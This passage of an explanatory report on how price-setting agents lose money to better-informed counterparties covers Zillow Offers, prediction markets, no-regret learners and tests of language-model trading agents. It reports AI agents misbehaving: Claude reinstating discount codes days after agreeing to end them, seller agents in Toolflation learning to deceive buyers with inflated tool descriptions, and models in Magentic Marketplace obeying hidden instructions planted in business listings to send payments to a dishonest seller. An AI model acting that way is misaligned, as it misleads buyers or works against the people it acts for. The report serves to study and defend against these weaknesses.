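In October 2021, the property website Zillow paused purchases by its iBuyer, Zillow Offers, citing a shortage of workers and builders to renovate its houses. Two weeks later, in November, it announced that it was closing the business. Kahn (2021), in *Zillow's house-flipping unit was vastly overpaying in some cities*, reports that Zillow then owned 9,800 houses, had contracts to buy another 8,200, and expected to lose 5% to 7% on them. Kiger (2021), in *Flip Flop*, puts the write-downs at $569 million, or about $30,000 per house.

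Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed forecasting, saying house prices had been far less predictable than the company expected. Such an error affects many houses at once, even if sellers know nothing that Zillow doesn't. Kahn describes a Bank of America analysis of more than 300 Zillow listings that fits this explanation. In Austin, Texas, Zillow had paid prices that implied a 27% annual increase since each house last sold, while a city-wide index had risen about 6% a year over five years. On average, it was listing those houses for 7% less than it had paid. The comparison with the index may exaggerate the overpayment, because owners could have improved their houses since buying them, but the asking prices show Zillow expected losses.

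Amit Seru, one of Buchak's co-authors, gives more weight to adverse selection. He told Kiger that Zillow entered the market late and bought unusual houses that its algorithm could not price well. To compete with ordinary sales during the pandemic, it also offered more for standard houses than its own model's estimates. These higher offers were deliberate, so they reflect neither forecasting error nor adverse selection. *Zillow Offers' "Volatile Error Rate"* (Lichtendahl and Boatright, 2022) presents adverse selection as one possible reason for the failure.

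Forecast errors and seller selection are hard to separate because each makes the other worse. Suppose a company's offers are 5% too high in half the months and 5% too low in the rest. If owners accept 1,500 offers in each high month and 500 in each low one, the company overpays by 2.5% on average, although its forecasts are unbiased. Owners can cause this without predicting next year's prices, as long as they notice when an offer is better than they could get elsewhere. An acceptance rate well above plan is therefore a warning that the offers may be too high, even if the sales team sees it as a success.

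Operating problems probably added to the loss. A house that waits for a builder costs money to hold, and its value has more time to drift from the forecast. But a labour shortage alone doesn't explain why so many houses were listed for less than Zillow had paid.

Most likely, Zillow's offers were too high across whole cities, its purchases skewed towards the most overpriced offers because owners could choose whether to accept, and delays left it holding the houses as the market cooled. Hidden defects may have contributed, but there is less direct evidence that they did. Buchak and colleagues' data end in 2018, before most of Zillow's purchases.

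### Prediction markets

Prediction markets show what happens when anyone can trade against people with better information. Their contracts pay $1 if a particular event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 40 cents corresponds to a 40% probability. On Kalshi, the largest such exchange in the United States, a maker posts an offer and a taker decides whether to accept it, so the maker is in the same position as the agent that sets prices.

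Ordinary users can lose money to the exchange's fees, to their own misjudgments, and to better-informed traders. Reports of their losses often combine the three.

Until April 2025, Kalshi charged takers a fee of $0.07 × P × (1 − P) per contract, where P is the price in dollars, and charged makers nothing. The fee on a 50-cent contract was 1.75 cents, or 3.5% of the stake. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) found that over this period takers lost an average of 31.5% per contract after fees, while makers lost 9.6%. The fee never exceeded about 7% of the stake, so without it takers would still have lost at least 27% per contract on average.

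These averages count every contract equally, whatever its price, so long shots dominate them. Buyers of contracts that cost 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money. In dollars, makers and takers together break even before fees, so the makers' negative average doesn't mean they lost money overall.

*Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett and O'Hara, 2026) analysed 41.6 million Kalshi trades. It compared contracts about one company or person, where a few insiders may know the outcome, with contracts about broad quantities such as inflation or the S&P 500. Trades in the first group moved prices more, and almost all of that movement was permanent, which suggests that more of the traders were informed.

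Makers should find those contracts hard to price. On a 50-cent contract where 20% of takers are informed, Glosten and Milgrom's method gives an ask of 60 cents, 10 cents above the middle price. The typical distance on Kalshi was about 3 cents, which is enough only if no more than 6% of takers are informed. Yet makers earned 1.91 cents per contract on single companies and people, compared with 0.82 cents on broad quantities. Both figures exclude fees and assume that makers hold their contracts until the outcome is known.

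Makers profit because takers are too willing to bet that things will happen. Contracts about single companies or people that were priced in the forties paid out only 37% of the time. On contracts in this group whose event did not happen, makers gained $18.2 million from takers who bet on it and lost $12.0 million to takers who bet against it. Some of the winning takers were informed and others were lucky, so the $12.0 million doesn't measure insiders' profits.

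Makers can win enough from optimists to cover their losses to insiders. Before the 2026 Super Bowl, students who had heard about Jeff Bezos's plans from his stepson bet that Bezos would not attend. Makers lost money to the early informed bettors but finished $29,274 ahead.

It doesn't always cover the cost. Another Kalshi contract let traders bet on whether Netflix would say "Warner Bros" on an earnings call. When an executive said "Warner Brothers", the price rose to about 90 cents, but the rules required the exact phrase. Traders who had read the rules bet against the contract, and makers lost $85,407 during the call. The rules were public, so anyone could profit by reading them carefully and trading with makers who treated the two names as equivalent.

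An agent might try to profit from this optimism by selling only bets that events will happen. In Bartlett and O'Hara's data, that strategy earned $9.9 million, more than twice the $4.6 million from trading both ways, but its return relative to its risk was a third lower. The event happened in every one of the strategy's worst 20% of markets. Makers who also bought from pessimists had some winning contracts in those markets to offset their losses.

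**Better information.** Inside information is harder to measure because traders rarely reveal why they made a bet. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) summarises two studies of Polymarket, another large exchange. Gómez-Cram and colleagues attributed most of the movement towards accurate prices to 3.14% of Polymarket's 1.72 million accounts, and flagged 1,950 accounts for possible use of non-public information. Mitts and Ofir flagged about $143 million in profits from bets whose size, timing and success were unlikely to be chance. Being flagged in either study does not prove that a trader was an insider.

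In April 2026, US prosecutors charged an Army sergeant, Gannon Van Dyke, with using classified information about an operation in Venezuela to make about $409,881 on Polymarket. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) calls this the first US federal indictment for insider trading on a prediction market. Platypus Economics describes a White House teleprompter operator who made about $100,000 on Kalshi by betting on what the president would say.

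Professionals can also profit without private information. Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, in *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, studied 588 million Polymarket trades and found that the top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of the profits. Successful traders mostly posted prices and waited, while unsuccessful ones accepted the prices on offer. The concentration of profits alone doesn't show that the winners knew more, since a few lucky people who bet heavily can also take most of them.

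The Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi's Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* (2026) estimates that Kalshi's takers lost $583.5 million between July 2021 and May 2026, on more than $32 billion of trading. It counts every taker as an ordinary user, although professionals and insiders accept offers too, so ordinary users may have lost more. The paper also doesn't specify whether the estimate includes fees, which matters a great deal because the loss is only about 1.8% of the money traded.

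An agent that wants to bet against these prices should be cautious about its own estimates. In City AM's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, Gómez-Cram reports that prediction markets correctly forecast 78% of company earnings outcomes a day ahead, compared with 62% for analysts.

### What a price-setter can do

An agent that sets prices has five main ways to limit its losses to better-informed counterparties. Each also costs it some good trades.

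- It can widen its spread or lower its offers. This works if enough uninformed counterparties will still trade, but no price works in the takeover problem.
- It can trade in smaller amounts. If the share is worth $110, an ask of $106 for 1,000 shares can lose $4,000 before the agent reacts, and the same ask for 100 shares can lose $400. Easley and O'Hara (1987), in *Price, Trade Size, and Information in Securities Markets*, show that the size of an order is itself evidence of what a trader knows, so the agent can charge more for large orders. It also has to update its price after each small trade, or an informed buyer will simply split a large order.
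- It can wait before accepting, which gives it time to check for news. The delay drives away people who value speed, and they are often the uninformed customers it most wants.
- It can inspect what it is buying. Even a rough test may be enough. If the buyer in the takeover problem learns only whether the company is worth more than $50 to its owner, it can offer $100 for any company that is. The owner always accepts, and the buyer makes $12.50 on average.
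- It can refuse to trade, as iBuyers do with houses that are hard to price. A market maker can also withdraw temporarily. Bartlett and O'Hara found that when trading in contracts about single companies or people became one-sided, makers tended to lose money on the trades that followed. This was not true of contracts about broad quantities.

The refurbisher can combine these measures. Without inspections, its best offer of $7,000 earned an average of $333 per lot. If an inspection costs $300 and reveals a lot's exact value, the agent can inspect every lot, pay $1,000 less than its value, and earn $700 per lot.

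The agent can do better by letting owners choose between $7,000 immediately and a price based on an inspection. Owners of the worst lots gain nothing from an inspection, so they can take the immediate offer, while owners of better lots ask for one. The agent then pays for inspections on only two thirds of the lots and earns $800 per lot on average. It learns part of what the owners know from their choices, before it pays for any inspection.

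## Guarding against counterparties who learn the agent's errors

The refurbisher's agent learns from whether owners choose an immediate price or an inspection, but owners can also learn from how the agent responds. A seller who deals with it every week can record which offers it accepts and refuses, and work out which goods it overvalues. A small loss that would have happened once can then recur on every deal.

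### From one error to a steady loss

Suppose the agent now buys single laptops of 20 different models, each worth $500 to it. It values 18 models correctly, overvalues one at $600 and undervalues one at $400, so its errors average zero. It buys any laptop priced at least $20 below its estimate. In a typical week, ordinary sellers offer one laptop of each model for $480. The agent buys 19 of them and makes $380.

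Another seller can get any model for $470. It doesn't know the agent's estimates, so it experiments.

| Week | What the seller offers | Machines the agent buys | Agent's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One of each model at $520 | 1 | $20 |
| 2 | 20 of the model it bought, at $560 | 20 | $1,200 |
| 3 | 20 of the same model at $600 | 0 | $0 |
| 4 | 20 of the same model at $580 | 20 | $1,600 |
| 5 | The same again | 20 | $1,600 |

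The first week's loss is too small for anyone to notice. The seller loses almost nothing when the agent refuses an offer, and the refusal in week 3 shows that the agent's limit is below $600. By the end of week 5 the agent has lost $4,420, and it will keep losing $1,600 a week until someone corrects the estimate. The model it undervalues doesn't offset these losses, because nobody sells it that model.

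The seller searches the agent's estimates for the largest error, so the earlier figures for the optimizer's curse apply. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard error of $50, the largest overvaluation averages about $77 among 10 models and $162 among 1,000. An agent that trades in more kinds of goods gives its counterparties more errors to find.

Suppose instead that a language model appraises each listing from scratch, with a standard error of $50, and the seller can keep resubmitting a machine worth $500 at a price of $560. The agent accepts if its estimate is at least $580, which happens 5.5% of the time. With 20 attempts, the seller has a 68% chance of a sale. If the agent reused its first appraisal, the chance would stay at 5.5%, provided it recognised the machine when the seller reworded the listing.

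Software can carry out this kind of search. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) describes a language-model negotiator that deals with the same opponent repeatedly. The negotiator generates several strategies, predicts how the opponent would respond to each, and uses the one that does best in the simulation.

### Regret and mean-based learning

The agent would lose less if it learned from its results, but some standard ways of learning create a new weakness. Researchers usually judge a learning rule by its regret, which here means the gap between what the agent earned and what it would have earned by repeating the best single action every time:

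regret per round = (total from the best fixed action − agent's total) / number of rounds

Suppose an agent makes $30,000 over 100 auctions, and the best fixed bid would have made $50,000. Its regret is $200 per auction. Under a no-regret rule, regret per round shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on, whatever the other side does.

*The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) shows that a no-regret rule must include some randomness. If an opponent can predict the agent's next action, it can arrange for that action to earn nothing and every other action to earn 1. A common solution, called exponential weights, picks each action with probability proportional to a weight that grows with the action's past payoffs. With 10 possible bids, payoffs between $0 and $1, and 10,000 auctions, its expected regret is at most about 3 cents per auction.

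Exponential weights and many other popular no-regret rules are mean-based, which means they almost never pick an action whose average payoff so far is clearly below that of the best one. Formally, if an action's total payoff so far is more than γT behind another's, where T is the number of rounds, the rule picks that action with probability at most γ, and γ approaches zero as T grows.

The rule makes the agent predictable. A counterparty that knows the agent's past payoffs can usually tell what the agent will do next, and may be able to influence those payoffs.

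### How a seller can take nearly everything

*Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) shows how a seller could exploit this. In its main example, restated here in dollars, a seller offers one item in each of 1,200 rounds. The item is worth 25 cents to the buyer in half the rounds, 50 cents in a quarter, and $1 in the remaining quarter. The buyer knows the item's value in each round and keeps a separate record of past payoffs for each value.

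A seller who charges the best fixed price earns $300 on average. Charging 25 cents, 50 cents or $1 gives the same result, because a higher price means fewer sales.

The seller can do better by offering the buyer a choice between bidding nothing and bidding $1. For the first 600 rounds, anyone who bids $1 gets the item free. For the last 600, they pay the full dollar. A mean-based buyer responds as follows:

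- When the item is worth $1, it bids throughout, because it never pays more than the item is worth.
- When the item is worth 50 cents, it gains 50 cents on each free item and then loses 50 cents on each paid one. Its total for bidding stays above zero until the very end, so it keeps bidding.
- When the item is worth 25 cents, it gains 25 cents on each free item and then loses 75 cents on each paid one. Its total reaches zero after 200 rounds of paying, and it stops.

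The seller earns $200 during those 200 rounds, when the buyer always buys, and another $200 during the last 400, when it buys half the time. The $400 total is a third more than the best fixed price would earn.

With more bidding options that each start out free and later become expensive, the seller can take nearly all of the items' value. Braverman and colleagues time the changes so that the buyer purchases in every round, whatever the item is worth to it, and finishes with almost no profit. In the example, revenue would approach the full $600 that the items are worth to the buyer. The same schedule works for any distribution of values, so the seller doesn't need to know what the buyer thinks the items are worth. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (2023) extends the result to auctions with several mean-based buyers.

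The buyer ends with almost no regret, because no single bid would have done much better over the whole period. Low regret therefore doesn't prove that an agent has avoided exploitation. The buyer could not have known to stop once the price rose because, as Braverman and colleagues point out, it had no way to tell whether the high prices were permanent or a passing anomaly.

Real sellers are unlikely to use such a strange auction, but a milder version is realistic. For example, a start-up may be the only bidder for searches on its own name and still face a minimum price that the search engine adjusts based on the start-up's past bids.

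### Learning rules that limit the loss

A buyer can partly protect itself by never bidding more than an item is worth to it. The seller then can't lure it into $1 bids, but can still gain by starting with a high minimum price and lowering it later. In the example, a bid of 50 cents always wins, while a bid of 25 cents wins only after the first 400 rounds. When the item is worth $1, the buyer keeps bidding 50 cents to the end because that bid built up a lead in total profit during the early rounds and never loses it, even though 25 cents would win in the later rounds.

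Braverman and colleagues also construct a no-regret rule that removes the seller's advantage. The buyer compares its earnings with what it would have earned from each fixed bid and from bidding as it does when the item is worth less. In the free-then-expensive auction, when the item is worth 50 cents to the buyer, it would notice that it earns more by bidding as it does when the item is worth 25 cents, which is to stop after round 800.

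| How the buyer learns | Most the seller can earn over 1,200 rounds |
|---|---|
| Mean-based, with bids above its value allowed | Almost $600 |
| Mean-based, never bidding above its value | About $350 |
| Also compares itself with its behaviour at lower values | About $300 |

*These figures leave out amounts that become negligible as the number of rounds grows.*

The last row shows what the seller would earn from the best fixed price. The rule stops the seller from gaining by manipulation, but the buyer still pays a monopoly price.

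*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) finds a similar limit for repeated games in general, called the Stackelberg value. This is the most a player can earn by announcing a strategy in advance when the other side responds as well as it can. Under mild assumptions, a patient opponent can earn close to this value per round against any no-regret learner. Whether the opponent can earn more depends on the game and the learning rule.

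The table shows a game in which it can. Each cell lists the opponent's payoff first and the learner's second.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, slightly above 0 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is zero. The opponent wants the learner to choose Right while it plays Bottom, but if it announced that it would play Bottom more than half the time, the learner would choose Middle. Instead, the opponent plays Top for the first half of the game, and a mean-based learner settles on Left. Then the opponent switches to Bottom. Left's total payoff soon falls below Right's, and Middle's is still low because of its losses in the first half, so the learner moves to Right and stays there almost to the end. The opponent earns nearly 2 per round in the second half, which averages to about 1 per round over the whole game.

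A no-swap-regret rule would avoid this. Under such a rule, the learner couldn't have gained much by replacing every use of any one action with another, such as Right with Middle. As Hartline explains, the learner starts a fresh record when it moves to Right. Middle would have earned 1 in each of those rounds, so the learner soon switches to it, and the manipulation fails.

Deng and colleagues prove that the opponent can't do better than the Stackelberg value in the long run if any one of three conditions holds:

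- The learner uses a no-swap-regret rule.
- The learner has only two actions and uses any no-regret rule.
- The two sides' payoffs always add up to the same amount, and the learner uses any no-regret rule.

The last condition rarely holds in trade, because a deal usually creates a gain for the two sides to share. The second condition does not apply to the first auction above, where the buyer had only two bids and still lost, because these results are for games with fixed payoffs and the buyer's value for the item changed from round to round. For the same reason, an ordinary no-swap-regret rule may not be enough for a bidder whose private values change. Such a bidder needs a stronger guarantee, such as the one in Braverman and colleagues' rule.

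*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves that for any learning rule without low swap regret, there is a game with fixed payoffs in which an opponent can earn far more than the Stackelberg value.

Even the stronger rules can take a long time to protect the agent. In one of Hartline's examples, the learner's mistake costs it far less than the opponent gains. If a mistake costs the learner 1 cent and gives the opponent $1, the opponent can make 50 cents a round while the learner's average regret is only half a cent. The stronger rules can also help the opponent find its best strategy. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) constructs a game where the opponent can do this in a manageable number of rounds against any no-swap-regret learner, but needs exponentially many against mean-based learners.

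### Customers who talked an agent into losses

These theorems don't apply to an agent built on a language model, which follows no fixed learning rule and can be persuaded as well as outmanoeuvred. In early 2025, Anthropic and the evaluation company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt over Slack with customers, nearly all of whom were Anthropic employees.

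When Claude ran a shop, customers talked it into offering discount codes, and others then used those codes to bargain down prices it had already quoted. It gave some items away, including a tungsten cube. When metal cubes became popular, it quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost, and the resulting losses caused the shop's steepest fall in value. An employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when 99% of customers were staff. Claude agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

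The shop had both problems. Claude underpriced the cubes, a valuation error that many customers could exploit, and it gave in to requests for discounts. Customers didn't need any special knowledge of the goods to benefit from either error, and the errors were costly because Claude kept repeating them.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, ran the shop. The shop's software now showed what each item had cost, and Claude had instructions to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Weeks with losses largely disappeared. Anthropic considers the required procedures among the most effective changes, but it changed many things at once, and customers had also tired of asking for discounts.

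Anthropic also added a second AI agent as chief executive to supervise the first. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but the supervisor tripled refunds and doubled store credits. It approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic attributes the supervisor's poor judgment partly to both agents using the same underlying model and so having the same blind spots.

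The shop had become good at ordinary sales but was still vulnerable to people looking for its weaknesses. As the old tricks stopped working, customers turned to new ones. Some tried to buy gold bars below the market price. An engineer proposed a contract to fix the price of onions for January, and both agents were ready to sign until another employee told them that US law had banned such contracts since 1958.

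### Bargaining strength and fixed habits

An agent can get a bad price even when no one has exploited its errors. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold the personal belongings of 69 employees, who each had $100 to spend. The agents negotiated without consulting the employees and made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000. Anthropic ran the same market four times, and in two of the runs each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5.

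For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. These differences are large given the median price of $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. But people rated the deals as about equally fair, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a scale where 4 is balanced. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed runs, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a difference that could easily be chance.

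The price differences measure bargaining strength. Any price between the least a seller will take and the most a buyer will pay benefits both, and the better model got a larger share of that gap. The experiment didn't test whether an agent misjudged what an item was worth, or whether others learned its mistakes. It does suggest that a company can't rely on complaints from an agent's users to find out that the agent is doing badly.

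Fixed habits are easier for a counterparty to exploit. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft in which AI assistants order from restaurants and hire contractors, which are also represented by AI agents. Every model tested favoured the first offer it received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time and, in many cases, almost never choosing the third. Even GPT-4.1, which compared offers most often, chose the first 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time when hiring contractors.

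The researchers also gave some businesses misleading descriptions, with fake awards, invented reviews, false warnings about competitors, or hidden instructions to the assistant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. Hidden instructions often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send all payments to the dishonest business. Newer models have replaced most of those tested, so the kinds of weakness found now matter more than which models had them.

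Bansal and colleagues note that neither side in their market learned from earlier deals. A business that did learn would soon discover that replying first is worth more than offering a better price. The preference for early offers is therefore a persistent error, like overvaluing the laptop, but a seller can exploit it with any product.

### Sellers that adapt

*Toolflation* (2026) tests what happens when sellers do learn. In each round, AI agents that sell software tools rewrite the tools' descriptions, and buyer agents choose a tool from the descriptions alone. The sellers' instructions don't mention rivals or honesty. All five models tested as sellers came to write descriptions that promised more than the originals, including information that the tools don't provide. The sellers also copied the wording of the competitors that buyers chose most.

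These sellers learned to deceive buyers by seeing which descriptions sold, without being told to deceive anyone or dealing with the buyers directly. This resembles the case of the seller with the worthless warranties, except that sellers can also copy a trick from one another, so blocking the one who started it may not be enough.

Adaptive counterparties don't always exploit what they learn. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test for agents that bargain on a person's behalf, includes a simulated opponent that takes full advantage of any secret the agent reveals. If the agent reveals its limit, the opponent offers exactly that and won't move. The paper notes that this opponent is deliberately harsher than current language models, which often fail to exploit a limit they know. An agent's designer shouldn't rely on that failure continuing, since a few lines of ordinary code can exploit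 a known limit.

### Defences and their costs

The simplest defence is to limit how much the agent trades with one counterparty. If the refurbisher's agent buys at most five machines of any model from one seller each week, the seller in the example can take $400 a week instead of $1,600. The right limit depends on how long the agent takes to discover its mistakes. If repair and resale take four weeks, the agent could lose $6,400 before the first results arrive without the limit, but only $1,600 with it. The limit also makes the agent turn away honest bulk sellers. A dishonest seller may open several accounts, so the agent also needs a limit for each model across all sellers.

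A more flexible version lowers the agent's maximum price by $5 each time it buys another machine of the same model from the same seller, until resale results justify raising it. The seller could take at most $680 in total, by selling at $580, $575 and so on down to $505. But an honest seller with several machines that the agent correctly values at $480 could sell only one at that price before having to lower its price or wait.

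An agent should also hide its reservation price, the worst price it will accept, from the other side. In a test in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), an agent is selling a used car for $15,000, with a secret minimum of $12,000, and the buyer begins by asking for the lowest price the agent would take. A language model can't reveal a number it doesn't have, so it is safer to keep the minimum in ordinary code that checks each offer and tells the model only whether the offer is acceptable.

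A counterparty can work out an agent's secret limit from the agent's decisions. If a seller knows that the limit is somewhere in a $200 range, eight yes-or-no answers are enough to find it to within a dollar, because each answer can halve the range. The agent's concessions also reveal the limit. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) gives the example of Alice, whose agent can spend up to $3,000 on health insurance. The agent's concessions shrink as it gets close to $3,000, so the insurer can guess her budget.

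The paper proposes randomising the agent's offers so that agents with similar budgets are almost equally likely to make any given sequence of offers. This makes it hard for a counterparty to tell a budget of $3,000 from one slightly higher or lower, though larger differences are easier to detect.

Randomness is less useful when the underlying estimate is wrong. Suppose the refurbisher's agent varies its maximum price by up to $20 up or down, choosing a new random amount for each machine. The seller's best reply is to ask $560, which the agent always accepts, so the agent's loss per machine falls only from $80 to $60. The agent also refuses half the correctly valued machines that ordinary sellers offer at $480, and its usual weekly profit falls from $380 to $200. A seller who can resubmit a machine would keep resubmitting it until the limit was higher.

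Limiting how much one counterparty's deals can change the agent's estimates guards against sellers who offer a few bargains to make their goods look valuable. But it also delays the agent's reaction when those sellers raise their prices. The buyer in the free-then-expensive auction keeps overpaying because its old gains outweigh its new losses. If it counted only the last 100 rounds, it would stop buying 50-cent items after about 50 rounds of overcharging, instead of continuing for all 600. However, with this shorter window, a brief run of bad luck could make it abandon a good supplier, and the seller could adapt by alternating between bargains and high prices more quickly.

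It may therefore be better to learn slowly from a counterparty's good deals and quickly from its bad ones. This requires separate records for each counterparty, and a language model may not use them unless told to. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) had language models negotiate repeatedly in groups where one member was secretly trying to prevent agreement. Keeping a trust score for each participant raised the rate of agreement by up to 23 percentage points, but only when the agents were told to use the scores in their decisions.

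A company that trains its own bidding program can choose a learning rule that provably limits how much a counterparty can exploit it, such as the one by Braverman and colleagues. This is worthwhile if the agent makes thousands of similar bids to one seller or platform that adjusts its prices. It helps little if the agent buys 250 lots a year, because the guarantee allows substantial losses over so few rounds.

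Training can also make language models harder to persuade. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested buyers against a seller who begs for a better price. After training, a 30-billion-parameter model went over its budget in 0.20% of cases, down from 7.81%. It also got better prices than much larger models, but it closed only 77% of deals, and some of the larger models closed more. A check in ordinary code could stop all overspending without training, though it wouldn't improve the prices.

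**Human approval.** A person can catch mistakes that the agent's designers didn't foresee, such as the illegal onion contract. In the second phase of the shop experiment, Claude had to check with someone before making a purchase. Bansal and colleagues recommend that people stay involved in high-stakes transactions. But each approval takes time, and a reviewer who sees hundreds of routine deals a day may stop reading them carefully.

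Which deals are reviewed matters more than how many. A rule that flags only purchases above $1,000 would never catch the seller in the laptop example, who charges at most $580 per machine, but flagging a sudden run of one model from one seller would catch the seller in week 2, before the agent had lost more than $20. The reviewer could then find the error by checking a single resale price.

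## Testing an agent before it handles money

Human review catches mistakes only once the agent has started to trade. A company can find many of them earlier and more cheaply by testing the agent in artificial markets, on past records and against simulated counterparties. Five tests cover most of what can go wrong.

| Test | What to vary | What to record | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
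| Auctions with a known common value | Number of bidders, size of errors, payment rule | Bids, wins, profit per win and per auction | Bids fall when winning is worse news, and winners don't lose on average |
| The takeover problem | Story, numbers, what the owner knows | Every offer | An offer close to the best one in every version |
| Choosing a strategy on past data | The strategy's rules and settings | Every variant anyone tried | A deflated Sharpe ratio of at least 95% |
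| Estimating a policy's value from logs | The method of estimation | The estimate and its 95% interval | The whole interval is above the current policy's value |
| A trained opponent | What the opponent may do, and how often | The most it can extract | Less than the company can afford to lose before it notices |

The company should set its pass marks before it runs the tests, and keep some fresh cases for the final attempt. If each bad version of an agent has a 5% chance of passing by luck, a company that tries 20 of them has a 64% chance that at least one will pass.

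### Auctions with a known value

Kagel and Levin's uniform model suits the first test because it has formulas for the correct bids. The tester draws an item's value from a wide range, gives each bidder an estimate within ε of it, and tells the agent the rules, ε and the number of bidders. The rivals are simple programs that follow the equilibrium rule. The table shows the correct bids for an estimate of 50 and ε = 12.

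| Bidders | First-price: highest bid that breaks even | First-price: equilibrium bid | Second-price: equilibrium bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46.0 | 38 | 50.0 |
| 4 | 42.8 | 38 | 44.0 |
| 7 | 41.0 | 38 | 41.4 |
| 10 | 40.2 | 38 | 40.4 |

An agent that makes the same second-price bid against nine rivals as against one has ignored what it can infer from winning. Under the first-price rule, the correct bid in this model doesn't depend on the number of rivals, so the tester should vary the size of the errors instead. The correct bid is 44 when ε is 6 and 32 when ε is 18.

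Some agents might lower their bids in any crowded auction, even when they have no reason to. Testing them in private-value auctions can reveal this habit, because adding rivals there should leave an agent's bid unchanged in a second-price auction and raise it in a first-price auction.

The range of values should be many times wider than ε, to avoid the ambiguity in the published GPT-4o results. A tester should also keep a separate count of bids above the highest possible value.

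With four bidders and first-price bids near equilibrium, the winner's profit has a standard deviation of about 3.9. After 250 wins, the standard error is about 0.25, which is small enough to detect an average loss of 0.50. The agent wins roughly one auction in four, so 250 wins take about 1,000 auctions. To test with fewer bids from the agent, a developer can ask it to bid on a few hundred different estimates, then use ordinary code to run those bids through a million simulated auctions.

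An agent can also avoid losses by bidding so low that it almost never wins. The tester should therefore compare the agent's profit per auction entered with the equilibrium figure, which is 1.2 in a first-price auction with four bidders.

### The takeover problem in several versions

Language models have probably seen the takeover problem and its answer, an offer of zero, in their training data, so a correct answer to the standard version is weak evidence of reasoning. The tester can change the numbers so that zero is no longer the right offer.

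| Owner's value | Value to the buyer | Best offer | Offer that ignores what acceptance reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 to $100 | 1.5 times as much | $0 | $37.50 |
| $20 to $100 | 1.5 times as much | $40 | $55 |
| $0 to $100 | 2.5 times as much | $100 | $62.50 |
| $0 to $100, but the owner doesn't know it and accepts $50 or more | 1.5 times as much | $50 | $50 |

An agent that has memorised the published answer offers zero in every row. One that ignores what acceptance reveals gets only the last row right. If an agent has learned to make low offers whenever it recognises a takeover, it gets that last row wrong.

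The tester should run each version with several stories, for example about a mine, a used book or a batch of laptops. If the offers change with the story even though the numbers are the same, the agent's success on the familiar version may not carry over to its real work. A language model's answers also vary from run to run, so each version needs perhaps 20 repetitions.

### Where a wrong bid comes from

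A failed test doesn't show whether the model reasoned badly or whether the software around it was at fault. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?*, the study in which small reasoning models earned 7% to 17% less than a calculator, separates these causes. It gave six models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters each, an item's private value and a list of five or seven possible bids with the chance of winning at each. The best choice is the bid with the highest value of

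chance of winning × (value − bid)

The researchers measured the gap between the calculator's performance and each model's performance without reasoning. They then let each model reason for 768 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The table shows how much of the gap this closed on the eBay data, and what caused the remaining gap.

| Model | Gap closed | Never valued the best bid | Arithmetic error | Ranked the best bid first, but hadn't finished the list | Finished the list, but chose another bid |
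|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | 85% | 2% | 5% | 44% | 48% |
| Qwen3-4B | 72% | 15% | 0% | 63% | 22% |
| Qwen3-14B | 72% | 20% | 3% | 59% | 18% |
| Qwen3-8B | 66% | 34% | 4% | 39% | 23% |
| Granite-8B | 65% | 11% | 22% | 6% | 61% |
| Phi-4-mini | 42% | 5% | 2% | 11% | 82% |

*The last four columns divide up the remaining gap.*

Much of the loss came from the limit on reasoning. With up to 4,096 tokens, the five models tested closed 91% to 100% of the gap. For four of them, generating a bid then cost about a cent at most, while even the least valuable scenario offered an expected profit of $1.75. Asking for a final list of each bid's profit didn't help, and it reduced Qwen3-8B's result from 66% to 44%, mostly because its longer answers exceeded the limit.

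Phi-4-mini's problem was mainly in the software. The program prompted the model for its bid before the model had marked its reasoning as finished, and the bid often differed from the one reached in the reasoning. When the researchers marked the reasoning as finished first, the model's result doubled to 84%. A company should therefore test an agent with exactly the software and limits it will use after launch.

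Closing the reasoning first didn't remove the bias towards high bids. With 768 tokens, the largest bid still made up 38% to 45% of the wrong answers from the four Qwen and DeepSeek models, compared with about 18% by chance. The researchers had shuffled the lists, so the bid's position doesn't explain this.

The models' written reasoning helped show which bids to trust. A simple program read the profit the model had written beside each option and flagged the answer if the model had not chosen the option with the highest profit. Depending on the model, the program caught 53% to 88% of wrong answers, and 58% to 89% of the answers it flagged were wrong. When the calculator's bids replaced the flagged ones, the share of the gap closed rose to between 84% and 100%. If reviewers could check only a fifth of the bids, using the program to choose them closed 89% of the gap, compared with 81% for choosing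 the model's least confident answers and 74% for choosing at random.

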